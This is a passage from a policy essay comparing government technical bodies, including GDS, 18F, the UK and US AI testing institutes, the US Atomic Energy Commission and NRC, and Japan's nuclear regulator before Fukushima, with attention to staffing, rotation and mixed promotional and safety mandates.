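Fulton's main volume is better as a diagnosis than as proof. The committee deliberately left most of the evidence to other volumes, and one member, Lord Simey, entered a reservation about the opening chapter. The committee also did not compare similar departments with and without rotation. The problem certainly persisted, though. *Reforming the Civil Service* (History & Policy, 2018) notes that the government carried out only some of the recommendations. In 2016 the minister for the Cabinet Office, Matt Hancock, was still telling officials that the days of the "gifted amateur" were gone (Brecknell, *Matt Hancock*, 2016).

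### The Government Digital Service

In 2011 the Cabinet Office set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) to improve public services online. It hired designers and software developers from outside government and put Mike Bracken, previously head of digital development at the Guardian, in charge. In October 2012 GDS launched GOV.UK, a single website that replaced the government's two main sites and later absorbed hundreds of others.

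GDS could also block other departments' plans, and few technical teams in Whitehall had ever had so much influence. Departments needed central approval for larger technology spending, and from 2014 new digital services had to pass an assessment against GDS's standard. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, took its side in arguments with other departments.

Maude left the Cabinet Office in May 2015. Bracken resigned that summer, and several senior colleagues left at about the same time. The spending review in November gave GDS £450 million over four years, so it did not lack money. But departments now had their own digital teams and wanted more freedom, and the new ministers were less inclined to overrule them.

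GDS also damaged its own standing through Verify, a system that let people prove their identity online. *Investigation into Verify* (2019), by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that the system had 3.6 million users against a target of 25 million by 2020. In 2021 a new Central Digital and Data Office took over much of the work on strategy and standards. Say's *Government digital functions move to DSIT* reports that the government moved both bodies from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2024. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* lists digital transformation among the responsibilities that went to the culture department.

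The departures of 2015 fit the model well, because the specialists left when their influence was falling and their pay had not suddenly worsened. They also fit other explanations. People who join a start-up inside government may plan to stay only a few years, and a popular leader's resignation can lead others to leave. Some of the loss of central control was a sign of success, because departments that had once left their websites to contractors now employed developers. Still, GDS's influence had depended heavily on one minister, and its staff could not count on the next one to maintain it.

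### 18F

The American government set up a similar team in 2014, a few months after the disastrous launch of its health insurance website, HealthCare.gov. The team was called 18F after its address at 18th and F Streets in Washington. It belonged to the General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings and purchasing, and it charged other agencies for its help. Most of its specialists came on two-year appointments that the agency could renew once.

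18F recruited capable engineers for more than a decade, even though a job with a four-year limit gives people little reason to learn the peculiarities of government. The engineers already had their main skills when they arrived and could take them back to industry. They helped build Login.gov, the shared sign-in system for federal services, and taught agencies to buy software in small pieces and test it as they went.

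18F had much less power than GDS had in its early years. Agencies decided whether to hire it and whether to take its advice. It was supposed to cover its costs from fees, but the General Services Administration's inspector general reported in 2016 that 18F had lost nearly $32 million since its launch. No statute established it. On 1 March 2025 the Trump administration closed it and told about 90 employees that they would lose their jobs. Thomas Shedd, the official in charge, called it "non-critical" in an email to staff. The government could hire equally good programmers later, but they would not know the agencies' old systems, or which reforms those agencies had already tried.

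### AISI and CAISSI

AISI has gone further than GDS or 18F to attract people from industry. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An AISI job advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, lists pay of between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority. The top figure consists of a base civil service salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, which makes up more than half of the total. The post falls outside the government's normal pay framework for digital specialists.

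The AI Security Institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But some posts require a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A researcher from California may therefore be able to start on many of the tests long before being allowed to see the intelligence behind the most sensitive ones.

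At the exchange rate of October 2026, £145,000 is about $195,000. US law caps most federal salaries at a similar level, a little under $200,000. Even ordinary research jobs at leading AI companies pay far more than either government can. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000 a year before shares, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though few testers could get an offer like that.

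The two institutes differ far more in their budgets than in their highest salaries. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, or about $89 million. CAISSI receives $10 million, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money.

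Both have changed leaders often, but in very different ways. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a career official who had worked in the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 he became interim head of AI policy at DSIT, a post that included responsibility for AISI, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the institute then borrowed Adam Beaumont, chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, to be interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over.

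Trendall's (2026) *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* describes De Zoete as a tech entrepreneur who had been a special adviser to a Conservative education secretary and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. De Zoete is neither a scientist nor a career official, but had helped to set up AISI. Three directors in three years is a lot, but none of the changes left the institute without a head, and other senior people stayed. Nate Burnikell, for instance, led safety work at the taskforce that became AISI in 2023. The biography *Nate Burnikell* lists several leadership posts at the institute since then, including one in charge of its research and evaluation teams.

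CAISI had no such continuity. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, ABC News reports. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also served as acting director.

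| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Money for about 40 employees at most, at $250,000 each |
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $89 million) | $10 million |
| Highest usual pay | £145,000 (about $195,000) | A little under $200,000 |
| Leaders in 2026 | Beaumont (interim), then de Zoete | A director for a few days, Fall for about three months, then the head of NIST (acting) |

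AISI's specialists also have better access to power, so they can reasonably hope that an important result will reach someone who can use it. In August 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025), she was to report directly to the prime minister and divide her time between Number 10 and the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that she kept a senior role under Andy Burnham, who also made her security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

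In the United States, influence seems to be moving from CAISI as an institution to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think the centre could gain prominence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings. The three officials may well gain influence, but White House staff seldom outlast the president they serve. Their colleagues in the Commerce Department will also have less reason to build expertise if the important decisions are made elsewhere.

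### Two years or twenty

The case for short-term experts is stronger in AI than in most fields. Someone who left an AI company last year knows how it trains its models now, which a tester who left in 2023 may have to guess. Fulton's committee complained about constant moves, but it also criticised lifelong careers for leaving officials with too little experience of the outside world. Many researchers could also accept a large pay cut for a while but not permanently. A tester who earns $195,000 but could earn $300,000 gives up $210,000 over two years of public service and $2.1 million over twenty.

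A laboratory with 100 specialists has to replace 50 a year if they stay for two years on average, and 20 a year if they stay for five. New arrivals need time to learn the testing software, get their clearances and find out whom to call in other departments, and by then a two-year appointment may be half over. Short-term staff may also be thinking about their next employer, which could be one of the firms they test.

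Later researchers on flying qualities at Langley could build on earlier flights because the laboratory had kept both the data and many of the people. Their experience stayed useful because aircraft in 1940 obeyed the same physics as those in 1930. AISI has to keep replacing its cyber ranges, so a tester's experience with particular tests becomes outdated much faster. Knowing how tests go wrong, and what ministers misunderstand about them, probably stays useful for longer.

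None of these cases isolates the effect of appointment length. GDS and 18F both relied on outsiders and both lost power, but politics had more to do with that than the contracts did. The most sensible arrangement is probably to hire people for two or three years to do work that depends on the latest technical knowledge, and to keep a permanent core of staff who choose what to test, maintain the methods and deal with ministers. The core staff also need technical training, or the institute will recreate the two hierarchies that Fulton's committee found, with experts on short contracts and generalists making the decisions.

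Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that Congress should make the American institute permanent by statute and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. Gailmard and Patty's model gives some support to making the institute permanent, since people are more willing to learn a job they expect to last. It also suggests that nonpartisan experts will still have strong opinions about AI policy. A statute could protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but an administration could still dismiss the director and senior staff within days, or move them to the White House, unless the statute protected them too.

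## Promoter and safety regulator in one body: the US Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had much of what today's AI institutes lack. Congress created it by statute, and it owned national laboratories and employed many of the country's nuclear experts, directly or through contractors. From 1954 it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, by which time public trust in its safety work was badly damaged.

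### Three jobs for one commission

When Congress created the AEC in 1946, it cared mainly about bombs. The law gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and left no room for commercial reactors. Five commissioners ran the agency, and the powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses, supervised it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The United States did not urgently need the electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that officials mainly feared losing the lead to the Soviet Union or Britain. The AEC now had to keep making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

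Electricity companies were interested but wary, since reactors would cost more than coal plants and might have accidents. The Joint Committee's Democratic majority was impatient, and in 1956 a bill requiring the AEC to build six pilot plants itself narrowly failed. The AEC therefore badly needed private reactors to show to Congress. This differs from capture as Stigler described it, because Congress had required the AEC by law to promote reactors, and the agency was often keener on them than the companies were.

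In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said he worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC's licensing procedure reflected this concern. To get a construction permit, a company had to show only "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant safely. It applied for an operating licence after building the plant. The AEC could therefore let construction start while safety questions were still open. This made sense for a new technology, but it meant that the hardest questions might come up after a company had spent its money.

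### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

The first serious test of the procedure came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. The site, Lagoona Beach in Michigan, was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public.

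In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to persuade a congressional committee that private industry was making progress. He mentioned that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The AEC approved it on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

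The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential. The committee's Democratic chairman, Clinton Anderson, responded in 1957 with a law that made the advisory panel a statutory body, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it wanted, which provided government insurance for reactor owners.

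Anderson's staff also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. That was a reasonable fear in 1957. Any government with only a few dozen AI specialists faces the same choice between one competent body with mixed duties and two weak ones.

In October 1966, part of the fuel in the Lagoona Beach reactor melted while operators were slowly raising the power. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, recounts that two pieces of zirconium, which the designers had installed to make a meltdown less dangerous, had broken loose and blocked the coolant. The accident damaged two of the 103 fuel assemblies and did not seriously threaten the public. The advisers had been right that nobody yet knew enough about such reactors, though the accident does not show that the AEC was reckless in 1956.

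### A small staff beside a large programme

The AEC tried to keep its promotion and regulation of civilian nuclear power apart. From 1961 Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of regulation, reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran everything else. In 1963 Price's staff moved to a building 18 miles from headquarters. But the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both, and in 1967 their chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated that they spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

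Price's regulatory staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, most of them far larger than any then operating. According to Walker and Wellock, the regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. The caseload per employee therefore rose to between four and five times its 1965 level.

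Most of the AEC's money for civilian reactors went to development. Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gives the figures:

| Fiscal year | Reactor development and regulation combined | Regulation alone | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% |
| 1971 | $232 million | $16 million | 6.9% |
| 1973 | $335 million | $45 million | 13.4% |
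| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% |

In 1969, the AEC spent about $25 on developing reactors for every dollar it spent on regulating them. This ratio helps explain why the development side had so much influence inside the agency. It alone does not prove that the AEC neglected regulation, because developing reactors costs more than inspecting them.

The earthquake rules are a good example. In November 1966 Price's staff drafted a rule against building reactors within about a quarter of a mile of an active fault zone. Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, objected that the draft would rule out many sites and make others too expensive. His division also wanted to protect its own project, a combined power and desalination plant on an artificial island off Los Angeles. After long discussions, the January 1969 draft dropped the outright ban on building over an active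 fault, though its other provisions made approval highly unlikely.

A promoter had rewritten a safety rule before the public saw it. Walker does not claim that the change led the AEC to approve a dangerous plant, and the agency turned down two sites in California because of earthquake risk. Walker describes a similar but quieter influence on individual licences. The development officials did not interfere directly, but Price's staff knew what those officials wanted and sometimes passed over the outside advisers' recommendations.

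Walker was the historian of the AEC's successor, which might have welcomed an unflattering account of the AEC. But he writes that he had complete independence, and he is often sympathetic to the AEC's engineers.

### An accident study that stayed in the files

Before Congress voted on the insurance bill of 1957, the Joint Committee asked how bad a reactor accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report now known as WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused $7 billion in property damage. Under the bill, private insurers and the government together would cover $560 million, or 8% of the property damage.

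The scientists could only guess at the probability, which they put between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. For a country with 100 reactors, that range runs from one such accident every thousand years to one every ten million years. The AEC gave the report to Congress, which passed the bill with little debate.

In 1964, with the insurance due to expire in 1967, Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked for an updated study. Reactors had become several times larger since the original study, so the worst case was now much worse. Brookhaven's draft calculations put it at up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. AEC officials hoped to balance these figures by showing that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but there was too little operating experience to prove it.

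In 1965 Seaborg wrote to the Joint Committee that the damage could be greater than the 1957 study had estimated. The letter gave no new figures and the AEC published no report. Congress extended the insurance that year. The drafts became public only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue for them.

The AEC could fairly say that the calculations assumed the failure of every safeguard, including the containment building, the structure around a reactor that is meant to hold in radioactive material. Publishing the figures with that explanation would have been awkward, but hiding them suggested that the agency did not believe its own explanation.

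### Who controlled the research

By 1966 the AEC's outside advisers had begun to doubt that containment would hold if the core of a large reactor melted. A task force of experts from industry and the laboratories confirmed in 1967 that it might not. After the AEC asked for changes to the draft report, the task force added more reassurance that a severe accident was unlikely, but it kept the finding in the published version.

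From then on, public safety depended mainly on emergency core cooling, the pumps and pipes that flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. Hardly anyone had tested these systems under realistic conditions. The AEC had been planning a reactor in Idaho to test them since the early 1960s, but the project was years late. Price's staff and the outside advisers wanted the results, but Shaw's division controlled the budget for safety research. The AEC moved money from the test reactor and similar projects to the fast breeder.

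Meanwhile utilities were building larger plants nearer to cities, partly because they and the AEC trusted the new safety systems. Hatz describes a recent model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can increase danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Something like this may have happened with reactors, since the cooling systems made bigger plants acceptable before anyone knew how well the systems worked.

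In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. When they let the coolant escape through a break and pumped in emergency water, steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it left through the same break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable, though they did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

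The AEC kept the results even from the Joint Committee while the agency worked on a response. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the agency issued interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules did not calm its critics, so it called public hearings.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only recently turned its attention to nuclear power, questioned the AEC's witnesses and obtained internal documents showing that two members of Price's staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against relying on the interim rules. Philip Rittenhouse, a researcher at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, named more than two dozen colleagues who shared some of his doubts.

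The AEC had plenty of technical capacity, and its experts had found the weak point in the rules. Their objections reached the public because lawyers and outside scientists could question the experts under oath. In its final rule of December 1973, the AEC tightened several requirements, for instance lowering the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

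When the Idaho test reactor finally began simulating such accidents in 1978, its fuel stayed cooler than the rules had assumed, and in 1988 regulators allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. The AEC had probably been right that the cooling systems would work, but in 1971 it lacked the evidence to say so, largely because it had spent the money on something else.

### The split

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles. In 1973 his successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who resigned. Demands for two separate agencies continued despite both steps.

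Nixon proposed the split during the energy crisis of 1973–74, partly because he hoped a separate regulator would license reactors faster. Many critics of nuclear power supported the split because they expected a separate regulator to be stricter. In *Public Law 93-438* (1974), Congress declared it in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work, and to ensure that both sides had adequate technical resources.

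Under the administration's original bill, the regulator would have had to borrow researchers from the new development agency or hire contractors. The Senate Committee on Government Operations insisted that the regulator have its own research office, with its own staff and access to the government's laboratories. Otherwise, the promoters would still have decided which safety questions were studied.

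The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with 1,970 of the AEC's employees. The development agency took 6,320 and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant drain from the reactor. Confusing instrument readings led the operators to cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped.

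President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook and had at times put the industry's convenience first. This is hardly surprising, since the same people had moved to the new agency, where they applied the same rules and defended the same licences.

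Other findings had little to do with promotion. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island. The NRC had also concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, the main subject of the 1972 hearings, and neglected small leaks. Kemeny and his colleagues thought the agency too often mistook compliance with its rules for safety.

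They wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more authority. Walker and Wellock describe what the NRC did next:

- it stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant;
- it toughened the training and testing of operators;
- it set up an office to study malfunctions across all plants, so that the next Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed;
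- it required plans to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a plant.

American reactors became much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because the industry had set up its own inspection body after the accident, and competition later gave owners a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. But the record since 1979 suggests that an industry can be productive under strict regulation.

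### The opposite complaint

Critics of the NRC say the split went too far. A regulator whose only job is safety takes the blame for an accident but seldom for the failure to build a reactor, even if a coal plant is built instead and its smoke kills people. The regulator therefore has a strong incentive to ask for more studies before approving a reactor.

Critics often note that no reactor went from first application to commercial operation under the NRC until Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023. Licensing took four years, from 2008 to 2012, and construction took another eleven, though some of the construction delays involved regulation. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and costs rose. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors that had started under the old system.

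*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation probably also raises some of the supervision costs, so the study cannot yield a single figure for the NRC's share.

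NuScale, a developer of small reactors, says it spent about $500 million on its design and the application to certify it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified the design in 2023, after about six years. Ten months later, NuScale's first customers cancelled their project because the electricity would cost too much. The NRC was slow and expensive, but a faster decision might not have saved the project.

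Politicians have threatened the NRC more than once. Wellock and Boyle describe efforts to dismantle both of the AEC's successors in the early 1980s. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes the NRC's troubles of the 1990s as a "near-death experience". A senator who controlled its budget had threatened deep cuts, and the agency began concentrating its inspections on the largest risks.

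### A new duty to be quick

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with large bipartisan majorities, cut fees for applicants with advanced designs and made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists. It also required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to commit to licensing efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. This need not bring back the dual mandate, because a regulator can consider the harm its delays cause without having to promote reactors.

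President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 goes further. It sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It requires the agency to revise its regulations wholesale and to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm. It also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956, to the minimum the law allows. By including a capacity target, the order makes a promoter's goal part of the policy that the regulator is supposed to serve.

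Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that almost 200 people had left the NRC since January and that nearly half of its senior managers were serving only in an acting capacity. ProPublica (2026) reported in *DOGE Goes Nuclear* that more than 400 people had left, from a staff of fewer than 3,000. The agency hired about 60 people in the administration's first year, down from nearly 350 the year before. When the NRC's funding lapsed, a notice on its website listed work under the executive order among the critical activities that would continue.

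So far the NRC has become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety evaluation for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the expected 27. It is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, like the one at Lagoona Beach. The NRC may be faster because it is better managed or because it asks fewer questions, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which until the plants have run for some years. The loss of experienced staff is easier to judge, because an 18-month deadline requires more reviewers and the agency has fewer.

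### Agencies with several goals

The AEC is only one case, and an unusual one, since it also made nuclear weapons. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), law professor Eric Biber explains more generally why agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main one. He draws on an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in which an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them well. Strong rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the other.

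A simplified version shows why good intentions may not help. Suppose that officials put each extra hour where it earns the most credit:

credit = importance of the task × chance that someone notices the work

Suppose Congress considers safety twice as important as new reactors, and so gives officials 2 units of credit for each hour of safety work it notices and 1 for each hour of reactor work. A new reactor is easier to notice than an accident that did not happen. If reactor work has a 90% chance of being noticed and safety work has a 30% chance, an hour on reactors brings an expected credit of 0.9 and an hour on safety brings 0.6. The officials therefore work on reactors, although Congress would prefer that they work on safety. In a separate safety agency they have no reactor work to choose, so they work on safety.

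Separating promotion from regulation does not make safety easier to observe, however. Officials in the new agency may still prefer work that others can count, such as inspections and paperwork, and the Kemeny Commission found something close to this at the NRC. Biber also points out that splitting an agency does not resolve the conflict between its goals. Someone higher up still has to choose between them, though two agencies are more likely than one to argue about it in public.

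In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan tested whether regulators with other duties perform worse, using scores that the White House budget office gave to about a thousand federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores ran from 0 to 100, and half of each score was based on the programme's results. Regulators that also had non-regulatory work did worse on average than agencies that only regulated or did not regulate at all.

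The comparison has weaknesses. The scores came from a political office and favoured programmes with measurable goals. Congress also does not assign duties at random, and it may give the hardest problems to agencies with several duties. Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate the duties, since some tasks need close coordination, which is harder across two agencies.

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. An interior secretary created it by order in 1982. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The presidential commission on the disaster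 reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the agency took less than 90 minutes to approve a risky late change to the plan for closing the well.

Two years before the spill, investigators had found that staff who sold the government's share of oil had accepted gifts from oil companies, and some had taken drugs or had sexual relationships with company employees. Many people therefore blamed the spill on the agency's capture by the oil industry. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, Carrigan argues instead that the agency did what elected politicians asked of it. Presidents and Congress had wanted more offshore drilling for years, and the spill record before 2010 had given them little reason to worry. The worst scandal involved a revenue office near Denver, while the Gulf's safety regulators worked in a separate part of the agency.

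Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary announced that three new bodies would take over leasing, revenue and safety. (Japan similarly took nuclear regulation away from its industry ministry after Fukushima, and Congress had removed the American aviation regulator's duty to promote air travel in 1996.) *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that almost six years later the new safety bureau was still using investigation policies that predated the spill. It also found that the bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it enforced the rules.

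## Japan's industry ministry as nuclear regulator, and the body that replaced it

Until 2012, the ministry that promoted nuclear power in Japan also regulated its safety. An independent commission then took over, while the plants, companies and most of the officials stayed the same. This allows a before-and-after comparison within one country, although the change came straight after one of the worst nuclear accidents in history.

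### An earlier accident and an earlier reform

In September 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction, which killed two of them. In a history of Japan's regulatory system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly blames the Science and Technology Agency, which had not properly assessed the hazards when it licensed the plant and later failed to notice that the operator was breaking the terms of its licence.

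In January 2001, during a wider reorganisation, the government gave most nuclear safety work to a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It placed NISA in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), whose energy department promoted nuclear power. NISA also dealt with gas, explosives and mines, and fewer than half of its roughly 800 staff worked on nuclear safety. The industry minister issued the licences. A small advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote guidelines and checked NISA's reviews.

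The IAEA (2007) considered NISA effectively independent of the energy department and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It was less satisfied with NISA's inspections, but a Japanese regulator, Masakazu Shima, said in the Associated Press report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) that Japan had never acted on that criticism. Morimoto and colleagues contrast this with Sweden, where the head of the nuclear regulator asked outsiders to judge its competence after an incident at the Barsebäck plant, and then followed their advice.

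### Short postings and borrowed knowledge

METI hired its career officials for life and moved them to a new post every two or three years, often between jobs promoting energy and jobs regulating it. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA in March 2011, had come from a post overseeing retail and distribution. When Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked on the day of the accident whether he was a nuclear expert, Terasaka replied that he had studied economics. He went back to his office that evening and left a deputy with technical training to advise the prime minister.

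In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learn a subject only if they expect to stay with it, and METI's officials knew they would be rotated to other posts. Rotation also discouraged them from upsetting the energy department's plans, because they might be working there two years later.

Staff rotation also broke up long reviews. In September 2006 NISA told the utilities to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. The review of the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant was still unfinished four and a half years later. If each official stayed for two years, at least three in succession would have had to learn the same file.

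NISA relied on a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for technical work. The government set it up in 2003, after it emerged that TEPCO had concealed cracks in its reactors. JNES carried out inspections and safety analyses with about 400 staff, many of them from manufacturers and utilities.

JNES in turn relied so heavily on material from the companies that it came close to delegating its work to them, though nobody had decided to do so. In 2009 an error came to light in a manual JNES had used to inspect fuel rods made by Global Nuclear Fuel. The examiners had not checked the manual closely, and JNES later found that it had made the same mistake in three earlier inspections. After the Fukushima accident, an outside panel found that JNES had often copied its inspection documents from the companies' drafts.

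### Warnings about tsunamis and loss of power

TEPCO built the first reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above the sea and originally designed them for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research office concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and put the chance at about 20% within 30 years. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effects. According to an email by a TEPCO employee, which came out in court many years later, the company's representatives resisted for about 40 minutes and NISA gave way.

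In 2006 a study group of NISA, JNES and the utilities found that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all power there. NISA knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the problem but did not order it to do so.

Two years later TEPCO's engineers used the 2002 assessment to calculate a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Instead of building defences, its managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* describes this as a decision to put off tsunami protection, which criminal investigations and trials later brought to light. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

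NISA could have pressed TEPCO harder in the meantime. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told NISA's advisory panel that TEPCO had ignored the huge tsunami of 869, which had left traces far inland. The next month NISA accepted TEPCO's interim earthquake report anyway, leaving tsunamis for the final report, which TEPCO privately expected to finish in 2016.

Japan's rules on loss of power were weaker still. Under a 1990 guideline, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating current, because engineers were expected to restore the supply soon. When the Nuclear Safety Commission reconsidered the question in the early 1990s, it asked the utilities to draft the reasons for keeping the guideline unchanged. American regulators later briefed NISA on measures they had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including portable equipment for a plant without power.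 NISA neither required these measures nor told the utilities about them.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators and electrical switchboards at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The cores of three reactors melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

### Two inquiries

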